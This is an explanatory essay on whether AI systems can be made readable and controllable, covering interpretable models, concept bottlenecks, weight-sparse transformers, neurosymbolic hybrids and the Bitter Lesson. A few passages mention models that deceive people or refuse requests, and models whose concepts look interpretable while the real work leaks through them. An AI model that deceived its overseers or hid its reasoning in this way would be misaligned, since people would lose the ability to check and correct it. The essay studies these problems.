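Rudin came to value readable models while working on New York City's power grid. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. The project is a good example of readability helping people find out why a system fails, but it is a single case described by someone who took part, and nobody ran the same project with a model the engineers couldn't read.

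The best-known controlled experiments had less encouraging results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the main design, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's weights and could follow its calculation, while others saw only its answer. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Every group saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people could see of the model.

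People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them, and when it made a large mistake, they were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who saw only its answer. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. The experimenters suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people and drew their attention away from how unusual the apartment was.

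Explanations of black boxes can have a similar effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from a program. When the program also explained its advice, people were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Their answers were no more accurate than when they got the advice alone.

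These results contradict the manhole story less than they seem to. The online participants had little at stake and judged one case at a time, whereas Rudin's engineers knew the equipment and were trying to improve the model itself. Readable models may well help experts debug a system over several months without helping a hurried clerk catch a bad decision. The experiments do count against one of Rudin's hopes from the COMPAS dispute, that a judge who could see the points would make better use of the score. That may still be true, but it needs testing on judges, because the people who could see the weights in these experiments did worse at this kind of correction.

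So experiments support only one of the four abilities that make up controllability. People can predict what a readable model will do if it is small enough. The evidence that people can find the cause of a failure comes from cases like the manholes. Whether people can change one behaviour or guarantee limits depends more on the model's form than on its users' psychology, so people can check this by calculation. An engineer can flatten an EBM's age curve without touching its debt curve. To guarantee a limit, a bank can add the most points the age curve gives anyone under 18 to the highest values of all the other curves and tables. If the total is below the cut-off for a loan, the model will never approve a minor whose age was entered correctly.

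## Can large neural networks be built to be interpretable?

An engineer can flatten an EBM's age curve because age means something by itself. But a language model works from pieces of words, and hardly any of its billions of weights mean anything on their own. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (19 August 2026), Rudin says that nobody can yet build an interpretable large language model, because the field hasn't worked out what interpretability would mean for one.

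The meaning of "interpretable" is fairly clear for a loan model, because a person can follow the calculation from the application to the decision. Nobody can follow the billions of multiplications in a large network, so researchers who want readable large networks settle for making part of the calculation readable, and they disagree about which part. Their methods all constrain the network while it trains, instead of explaining it afterwards.

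### Likeness to stored examples

Rudin's group developed *prototype networks*, which classify a picture by comparing patches of it with patches of training pictures. To tell woodpeckers from kingfishers, an ordinary image network divides each photograph into a grid, perhaps 7 by 7, and describes each cell with a list of learned numbers. A prototype network also stores some lists of the same length. During training, the program adjusts each stored list until it matches the list for a patch of a training photograph, such as the red crown of one woodpecker.

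Given a new photograph, the network finds the cell closest to each prototype, turns the distance into a similarity score, and takes a weighted sum of the scores for each species. If the photograph scores 0.9 for the red crown and 0.2 for a kingfisher's blue back, and each prototype adds 5 times its score to its own species' total, the totals are 4.5 and 1.0. A reader can compare the matching patches side by side and check the addition.

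People can also edit the prototypes. If the pneumonia network that responded to the word "portable" had been built this way, it might have had a prototype showing that word, which a radiologist could have deleted. But the deletion might have made the network less accurate. Donnelly's dissertation, *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, addresses this by building many prototype networks with nearly the same accuracy, so a user who objects to one network's reasoning can switch to another. The dissertation describes its interpretable models as performing as well as black boxes, but one of them, AsymMirai, did somewhat worse than Mirai, so the claim needs checking case by case.

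The comparison step adds little computation to an image network, which typically has tens of millions of weights. But the network also learned what counts as similar. It may score two patches as close because both are red or because both photographs are slightly blurred, and the side-by-side pictures don't show which feature it used.

### Named concepts, and what leaks through them

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network estimate concepts that people have named in advance and base its answer only on those estimates. For example, a network might estimate from a knee x-ray whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space has narrowed. A short formula then grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that entry, and the formula will produce a new grade. However, somebody has to label the training x-rays for every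 concept, and the grades will be less accurate if the list of concepts omits something useful.

The names can also be misleading, because a concept's value may carry information that has nothing to do with its name. This is called *leakage*. Suppose a bank trains a network to read scanned letters from employers and report one concept, "steady job", as a number between 0 and 1. A second stage grants the loan if the number is high enough. The bank trains both stages together on past loans, and in its records people from one district repaid less often. The network might then produce these values:

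| Applicant | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No steady job | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An auditor who rounds these values to yes or no will find the concept right every time. But if training has set the loan cut-off at 0.85, the bank refuses everyone in the poorer district, including people with steady jobs. The auditor would probably read 0.8 as slight doubt about the job, when it comes from the address on the letter.

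Training can easily favour this arrangement. With the error measure from the loan network, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.9 for a steady job raises the concept error from about 0.11 to 0.22. If the two errors count equally, the total error falls whenever the hint about the district reduces the repayment error by more than this increase.

Rounding the concept to 0 or 1 before the second stage stops this leak. It works less well with many concepts, because ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and a network can encode other information by getting unimportant answers wrong. The bank could also train the concept stage separately, without data on who repaid. Training then no longer rewards leaking, but the concept values may still differ between districts by accident, perhaps because employers in one district write vaguer letters, and the second stage can learn to use that difference.

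Leakage matters most for guarantees. If the bank's "steady job" input also carries information about an applicant's address, the address can affect the decision. A reader could easily conclude otherwise, because the second stage has no other input.

### A language model with a concept layer

In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that appears to be the largest yet described as interpretable by design. The release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any piece of text it generates to the words it was given, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), cites a concept bottleneck for language-like data that is a little older than Steerling-8B and was built for designing proteins.

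Steerling is a *diffusion* model, which starts with blank positions and fills them in over several rounds. A pseudonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes it as a fairly ordinary diffusion model with one added layer. Just before the network produces its output, this layer converts its internal state into a small number of active features, and training appears to push those features to match labelled concepts.

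People can edit a model's output by turning concepts up or down. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates three such edits: steering a generic prompt towards a chosen subject, suppressing a concept the model would otherwise have expressed, and combining several concepts at once. The software adds a concept only at positions that are still blank, which matches the training conditions and keeps the text fluent. The version used in that work was not trained to follow instructions. In June, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a platform in *Introducing Clarity* that runs on a version with this training. The company offered it by invitation as a research preview.

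Guide Labs says Steerling performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. If so, making the model readable may have reduced its performance only a little, though a comparison with other developers' models can't separate the effect of the concept layer from differences in data and training. The company also says that concept controls can replace thousands of safety training examples. That would make it easier to change one behaviour without disturbing others, but the demonstrations mainly show the behaviour that was supposed to change. Showing that the rest stayed the same would require measuring the model's performance on unrelated tasks before and after each edit.

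The forum post objects that a model trained to make its concepts look right could appear interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. The steering examples partly answer this, since turning a concept up changes the text, but they don't show that the model normally relies on that concept for what its name describes. If an engineer switched off a concept called "contract law" and the model kept drafting contracts using other concepts, the name would be a poor guide to what the model was doing. This is the same leakage problem as in the bank example, but a large network has many more places where information could leak.

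The layer's position also limits what people can read. If the post describes the design correctly, most of the 8 billion weights come before the layer where the concepts appear. A reader might learn that the concept "medicine" made the word "dose" more likely, but not how the network arrived at 50 milligrams instead of 500.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inner steps readable as well. They worked with *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones. The other layers resemble the middle units of the loan network and process each position separately.

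In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others, and a single idea may be spread across hundreds of units. Gao and colleagues changed the training so that after every step the program kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. The program kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 survived. At that rate the loan network would keep at most one of its 701 numbers, so these models need very many units. But each unit has only a few connections, which makes an idea less likely to be spread across many units.

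The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tests, such as closing a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each test, a program searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could do the task with an error of 0.15 when every other unit was frozen at its average value. That error corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the models were using these parts.

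The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

A circuit for closing brackets is more revealing, because it contains a mistake. To decide whether a list has another list inside it, the model averages the number of open brackets per word or symbol so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold, when it should simply count them. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 symbols would average 0.2, and the model would correctly treat the list as nested. After 40 symbols the same two brackets would average 0.05, and the model would get the answer wrong. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the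 circuit and then produced it by making the list longer. They also made the model treat a simple list as nested by putting stray brackets in a comment before it. The long-list trick also worked on ordinary transformers of similar ability. Using the circuit to predict what the model would do in untested cases is better evidence of understanding than giving a unit a plausible label.

These were favourable cases, though, because Gao and colleagues chose the circuits by hand, partly for their apparent simplicity. Each still took about a day's work. The units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

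In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of a weight-sparse model people can interpret without first choosing a task. They switched off one nonzero weight at a time, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model briefly describe what those places had in common. One weight, for instance, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". They then tested each description on fresh text. A description passed if switching the weight back on only where the description applied repaired at least 75% of the damage to the predictions, and switching it on everywhere else repaired no more than 25%.

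About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao's models had descriptions that passed reliably, compared with about 10% in a sparse model trained on children's stories and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Many of the weights that failed have almost no effect, so the failure rate overstates how much is unexplained. Still, only about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed. The descriptions that pass show when a weight matters but don't fully explain what it does.

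Gao and colleagues also tried editing an ordinary transformer through a sparse one. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* at every layer that translate each model's internal values into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model write a colon where a line of code should end, had a weaker effect. Both are early results on very small models, but they suggest that people may not need to run a readable model to benefit from one.

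### The distance to frontier models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, partly because chips are fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form solid blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

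The researchers hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion words and word pieces. Training computation grows roughly with the product of those two numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion words and word pieces. If sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation at GPT-3's level, a sparse GPT-3 would take between one and nine times as much as Llama 3.1. Better training methods since 2020 would reduce this, but training would still be very expensive for a model that only matched one from 2020.

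Steerling is much closer, at least in size. It trained on 1.35 trillion pieces of text. Llama 3.1 had about 50 times as many weights and trained on 11 times as much text, which took roughly 560 times the computation. Most developers of the leading models since then haven't published comparable figures, but Steerling is probably even further behind those models.

To reduce the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model and its bridges only on a narrow range of text where a large model might deceive people or refuse requests. The rest of the large model would remain uninterpreted. They also raise the possibility that very capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, an interpretable version could be too long for anyone to follow, even if every part were clearly labeled.

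## What does Gary Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI claim?

Rudin and the builders of sparse networks want people to be able to read the learned part of a system. Gary Marcus would leave that part unreadable but use explicit rules, records and programs for some of its work. His main objection to neural networks is that they don't reliably learn rules that apply to every case, rather than that they are opaque. He has argued this since the 1990s, most fully in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001).

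### Why a network can miss a simple rule

Programmers state general rules with *variables*, which are names that can stand for any value. The instruction "output = input" works for any number, even one nobody has ever typed, because the computer does the same thing whatever value the variable holds. Marcus calls this an *operation over variables*. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes experiments from 1997 in which he tried to teach this rule to small neural networks by example. He wrote the numbers in binary (15 is 1111), gave the networks one input and one output for each digit, and trained them only on even numbers. They then copied even numbers correctly, including some they had never seen, but failed on every odd number, for example answering 14 when given 15.

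The training method explains this. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was 0 in every training example. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value that passes through it, so the weights leading from that input never moved from their random starting values. The network also learned to output 0 for the last digit every time. Training it to copy the other digits didn't help with the last one, because each digit had its own weights.

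The network's answer also fits the training data perfectly. "Copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" give the same output for every even number, so the examples are not enough to determine which rule is right. People choose the first because they treat all digits alike. Engineers can build the same assumption into a network by making the digits share one set of weights. Marcus accepts that image networks already do something similar, which helps them recognise a circle anywhere in a picture. But he objects that this fix covers only one kind of problem.

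These experiments can't settle what a transformer learns, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. The sparse transformers that OpenAI's researchers analyzed offer some evidence for each side. The bracket circuit, which averaged instead of counting, failed on long lists, much as Marcus would expect. But the quotation-mark circuit copied whichever type of mark it found, which is close to what a variable does.

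Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, allows for this. He would call it a victory for both camps if a successful network turned out to contain parts that work like variables and operations, and a defeat for symbols if it contained none. His thesis is therefore testable, but only by working out how the network operates, which nobody has done for a large language model.

### Knowledge, reasoning and world models

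In his 2001 book, Marcus named two other things that networks lacked. One was a way to build meanings out of parts, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably differs from "astronaut rides horse". The other was a set of records that distinguish individuals from the kind they belong to. He warned that a network without such records would overgeneralise, and he sees the false statements that chatbots make up as an example.

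The 2020 essay turns these ideas into a research programme. One of its examples uses GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Its prompt described six frogs on a log, of which two leave while three more join, and GPT-2 continued that there were now seventeen. A program with a record of the log would store 6, subtract 2, add 3 and get 7. That record is a very small *world model*, a description of a situation that a system updates as things happen. (Marcus's own term is "cognitive model".)

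He also wants the system to have a large store of general knowledge, such as that any liquid will probably leak from a broken bottle. The system would learn most of this, but he would build in basic frameworks for time, space and causality. Finally, it would need a way to reason with this knowledge. Cyc, the store of common-sense axioms, could draw subtle conclusions about who believed what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus wants systems that can build a model of the plot from the text themselves. He thinks a hybrid design is necessary for all this, but not sufficient.

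### Capability is one claim, control another

Marcus also claims that hybrids would be easier to trust, which needs separate evidence from his argument about what hybrids can do. A language model that passes its sums to a calculator will make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but its users can't predict any better what it will do with the results. A bank that replaced its neural network with five written rules would gain control but might make worse loans.

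Marcus's 2018 paper lists ten limits of deep learning, with opacity, untrustworthy answers and difficulty of engineering as separate items. He writes that it remains unclear how much opacity matters in the long run, and that it might not matter if a system is robust and self-contained enough. In 2020 he adds that reliability doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, which also depends on values and good engineering practice.

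Marcus makes the case for trust in more detail in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written with Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic facts, each with a known source. Lenat and Marcus also want everyone the system affects to be able to inspect its ethical principles. Cyc already records every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact it uses.

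Cyc's language, CycL, can express nearly anything people say in English, but general reasoning in such an expressive language is extremely slow. To be fast enough, Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them works out all the chains of "is located in" beforehand, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The team switched off the general-purpose reasoner after noticing that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. Cyc can therefore miss conclusions that follow from its own axioms, which weakens any guarantee that depends on Cyc finding every contradiction.

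Lenat and Marcus suggest five ways to join Cyc to a language model. Cyc could catch false statements, generate true sentences for training, take in rules that the model proposes, draw further conclusions from a conversation, or supply explanations. Much of this depends on translating between English and CycL, so they asked GPT-3 to translate a test question about whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. GPT-3's translation looked right at first, but it made the date the thing that touched the object, left out "you", and got several of the terms wrong.

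Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might still be able to repair such output if it also had the original sentence. But Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that the output was "absolutely garbage". GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models are much better at writing formal languages, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. A wrong translation is still a risk, though. As with the misread payslip, Cyc would reason correctly from a false premise and print a tidy record of every step. Someone could catch the mistake by checking the premises, but would have to know to look there.

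Cyc's explanations are also limited in a way Rudin would recognise, because they don't show how another system reached its answer. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical methods linked genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the links were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of biological steps behind each link. One chain ran from a mutation to early osteoporosis and predicted slightly raised vitamin D along the way, which researchers could check in patient records. That is good evidence about the disease. But if a language model had suggested the link, Cyc's chain would be a post-hoc explanation of the model's answer, since the model might have arrived at it differently.

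Outsiders can't easily test the proposal either, since Cyc is complex and proprietary, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out.

### Evidence from pictures and robots

Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, has built hybrids that answer questions about pictures. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program reasons about them. To check whether the rubber object is behind the green one, such a program could find the green object, find what lies behind it, and check whether any of that is rubber. Mao told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many, and with 1% as many it still reaches 92%. The hybrid's network has to learn what rubber looks like, but it doesn't have to learn how to combine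 "rubber" with "behind", because people wrote those steps.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), the paper behind this work, counts images, while Mao's 700,000 probably counts questions about them. She and her colleagues trained the hybrid on 5,000 of the 70,000 available images, and it identified the properties of objects with about 99% accuracy. However, the part that finds the objects had already been trained on 4,000 other images in which every object's position was marked. Including those, the hybrid used about 13% as many images as the full set, which is still a large reduction. The task was also much easier than it would be with photographs of a kitchen, because the images are computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and a few hand-written operations cover most of what anyone could ask about them.

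In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a more dramatic result from robotics. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks one at a time and never puts a larger block on a smaller one. They compared a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner with two networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better network 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both networks failed. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

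The longer task could explain some of the networks' failure, because three blocks take at least seven moves and four take fifteen. If each move is equally likely to go wrong, a success rate of 34% over seven moves implies about 10% over fifteen. The networks scored zero, which is somewhat worse, although with few trials that could be bad luck. By the same calculation, the hybrid should have managed 90%, so it also did worse than the extra moves would explain.

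The puzzle's exact rules are ideal for a planner, and Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built. Purely learned robots can do far better than 34% on other tasks. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), further training by trial and error raised one network's success on a set of long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. So 34% is a poor estimate of what learned robots can do in general, though this result doesn't show that one could solve a taller tower.

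Mao and Duggan measured accuracy, data use and energy use, so their results support the claim about capability. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) is more relevant to control. In its design, explicit constraints rule out actions that are impossible in the current situation, so the language model doesn't have to work out which ones are impossible at every step. Models with 4 to 27 billion weights using this design outperformed larger networks that acted directly on images. An engineer could use the same mechanism to forbid dangerous actions, but it would work reliably only if the system's record of the situation were correct.

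### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus made his best-known prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus in March 2022. It opens with a failed forecast from 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years. Marcus later summarised his own prediction as a claim that more training data and computing power would not by themselves fix faulty reasoning, made-up facts or behaviour that departs from what people want.

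Critics say scaling kept working. A month after the essay, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and its president, Greg Brockman, posted a picture the program had made from the words "deep learning hitting a wall". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a commenter on Marcus's newsletter called it a significant advance over GPT-3.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argues that many of the later gains came from symbolic tools. In 2023 OpenAI began letting its models write and run Python code. Researchers at Apple found that models working without code broke down on the Tower of Hanoi with eight rings, and another group got much better results by letting models use code. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart of results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, showed a large gain from tools and what Marcus took to be diminishing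 returns from computing power alone.

The Grok result is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. xAI reported about 25% without tools and 39% with them, but the tools included web search as well as Python, and looking up a fact isn't symbolic reasoning. The same month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported language models that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. Models have improved a great deal since, so we can infer little from one company's 2025 curve about where scaling stops. Marcus's narrower claim has held up better. He noted in 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model that could call Python, made up facts more often than its predecessor o1.

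Part of the disagreement is about what counts as symbolic. Marcus includes techniques such as trying several solutions and combining the results. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take part directly in learning or inference. Under their definition, a call to Python probably qualifies, but a vote among several answers from the same network probably doesn't. Marcus's definition is broad enough that it's hard to think of an advance since 2022 that he couldn't cite as support for his case.

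Many researchers agree with him about the need for symbols. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said no, and most thought AI would need to make heavy use of symbolic methods. But Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake. The survey measured researchers' expectations about capability, so it doesn't show whether they thought hybrids would be easier to control.

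### Has the thesis become weaker?

Some critics say that Marcus began by dismissing deep learning and now claims credit when it works with a few tools attached. He replies by quoting his 2018 paper: "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning." In that paper he called deep learning "one tool among many" and argued for hybrids, so he is right that he didn't dismiss it. His broad definition of hybrids isn't new either, since he already counted Google Search and the Go program AlphaGo as hybrids in the 2020 essay.

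But some of his claims have softened. In 2020 he wrote that there was "no obvious way" to connect transformers to more sophisticated systems for reasoning, and that researchers might do better to work on something other than improving word prediction. His main evidence for neurosymbolic AI is now language models that call Python. He also conjectured in 2020 that robust intelligence required hybrids, whereas *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls them the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

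Marcus doesn't claim that the current hybrids are what he had in mind. In his 2025 essay, he says that attaching a code interpreter to a language model is probably not enough, because the network still writes the code and does so less reliably the further a problem is from its training examples. Claude Code, a programming agent, impresses him, but he says it still can't be trusted. This is a serious gap for control, because a person can read the program that o3 writes to fill a crossword grid but can't see why the network wrote it or predict what it will write next.

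## How often have learned systems beaten hand-built ones?

Marcus wants to put designed parts back into AI systems, but researchers have spent decades taking them out, usually because methods that relied less on human knowledge worked better. The best-known account of this pattern, Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

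In the cycle Sutton describes, researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, and the program improves for a while. Then progress levels off, and a rival method that uses far more computation overtakes it. He thinks this keeps happening because a research project lasts only a few years. If computing power stays fixed for that long, adding knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing gets so much cheaper that the added knowledge stops mattering or even gets in the way.

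### Search is designed too

Sutton names learning and search as two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. A search program, such as CORELS, compares possibilities using a procedure that people wrote. Suppose a chess program has found a move that leaves it at least 0.3 pawns ahead whatever the opponent does. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that would leave it a pawn behind. It can reject the second move without checking other replies, because the opponent could choose that reply.

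Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had largely written by hand. Sutton uses it as his first example, but acknowledges that learning did not play a big role in it. In his account, Deep Blue used a lot of computation to outdo other hand-built programs, whose designers had tried to give them a human understanding of chess. Scientific American summarises the episode as a win for programs that were "fed lots of game data", which doesn't match what Sutton wrote.

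Sutton objects to building in conclusions about a subject, such as what makes a good pawn structure, but not to building in a general procedure for finding them. He thinks built-in knowledge like MYCIN's rules about bacteria will lose, but he doesn't think that of a readable search procedure, so his essay isn't simply an argument for neural networks.

### Six results, and what lost

The table gives one well-known result from each of six fields.

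| Field | Year | Result of the learned system | What it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | Word errors on recorded phone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5% | An older statistical model, also fitted to data |
| Image recognition | 2012 | Wrong on 15.3% of photographs with five guesses each, against 26.2% for the runner-up | Hand-designed image features with a trained classifier |
| Translation | 2016 | About 60% fewer errors on simple sentences | Phrase statistics, also fitted to data |
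| Chess | 2018 | AlphaZero won 155 games of 1,000 against Stockfish and lost 6 | Hand-written search and scoring |
| Protein structure | 2020 | AlphaFold 2 scored about 87 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, against about 40 for the best entry in 2016 | Mixtures of physics and statistics |
| Weather | 2023 | GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures | Equations of atmospheric physics |

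The neural network won every time, but in speech and translation it beat another learned system. Written rules had lost in those fields much earlier, so the case against them there doesn't depend on neural networks. Sutton describes a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA in the 1970s, in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. In translation, Google replaced its rule-based system with a statistical one in 2007, nine years before it switched to neural networks.

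Learned models still depend on hand-built ones in weather forecasting, which looks like the clearest defeat for a hand-built system because the older models contain centuries of physics. GraphCast learned from about four decades of past weather that a physics model had helped to reconstruct from scattered observations, and each new forecast starts from a similar reconstruction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own learned model into regular service in February 2025 and kept its physics model running alongside. The learned model took over the step of predicting next week's weather from today's, while estimating today's weather still relies heavily on the physics equations.

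### What AlphaFold 3 left out

Protein structure prediction is an unusual case because the same developers first built knowledge in and then removed some of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. Google DeepMind built a good deal of geometry into it. The model treated each amino acid as a set of rigid pieces joined at adjustable angles. Its calculations came out the same however the protein was turned in space, and training penalised impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms.

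AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped the rigid pieces, the built-in treatment of rotation and those penalties. It starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure. The developers taught it that a rotated protein is the same protein by randomly rotating the training examples. AlphaFold 3 also relies less on comparisons with related proteins. These changes made the system more general, because all molecules have atoms but DNA and most drug molecules aren't made of amino acids. It was more accurate than earlier tools on many combinations of these molecules.

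But the older design, AlphaFold 2, ruled out some mistakes that AlphaFold 3 can make. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 2 could not get the handedness of an amino acid wrong, because its rigid pieces came in only one form. On one test set of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of its predictions. It also sometimes puts atoms on top of each other. Its developers reduced these errors by ranking several predictions and marking down the ones that broke the rules. A biologist would probably accept losing AlphaFold 2's guarantee in exchange for a better system, since a program can check the handedness afterwards.

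### Cyc

Cyc, begun in 1984, is the most determined attempt to do the opposite of what Sutton recommends. Its builders wrote down common sense one statement at a time. Cyc can conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile because it stores the facts that a daughter is a child, that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. It was used in the work on genes and disease with the Cleveland Clinic, and Scientific American credits it with inspiring other projects, including Google's Knowledge Graph, which holds more than 500 billion facts. Explicit stores of facts have done well, even though Cyc itself never became a general intelligence.

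The robotics researcher Leslie Kaelbling thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules, such as that parents love their children, have so many exceptions. There seems to be no published head-to-head test of Cyc against a language model, but pronoun puzzles give a rough measure of how quickly learned systems caught up on common sense. To understand "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a program has to work out that "it" means the trophy. In a public contest in 2016, the best program resolved 58% of pronouns of roughly this kind. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar puzzles, but no hand-written axioms, resolved about 90%. Researchers have since questioned how much common sense the puzzles require, because word associations give some of the answers away.

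### Stockfish kept its search

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the volunteers who develop Stockfish adopted a neural network to score positions but kept their hand-written search. The network they added in 2020 was small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and in 2024 they released a version with no hand-written scoring left. Stockfish is still the strongest chess program.

Stockfish fits Sutton's essay rather well, although his critics cite it as evidence that he underrates symbolic methods. It no longer has the part that encoded human opinions about chess, but it still uses search to turn computation into better moves. It fits less well with his 2025 remark that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake, because search is hand-crafted and removing it would make Stockfish much weaker. He may have meant only hand-written knowledge, in which case the remark adds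 little to the essay.

### Rules at the wheel

In driving, written rules have stayed competitive with learned systems for much longer. The main evidence comes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of real driving, in which a program controls a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time. The program is only a *planner*, which decides where the car should go, and it receives the exact position of everything else from the simulator. Scores run from 0 to 100 and cover progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort. A crash that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

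Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, began with a rule for following the car in front that was more than 20 years old:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²).

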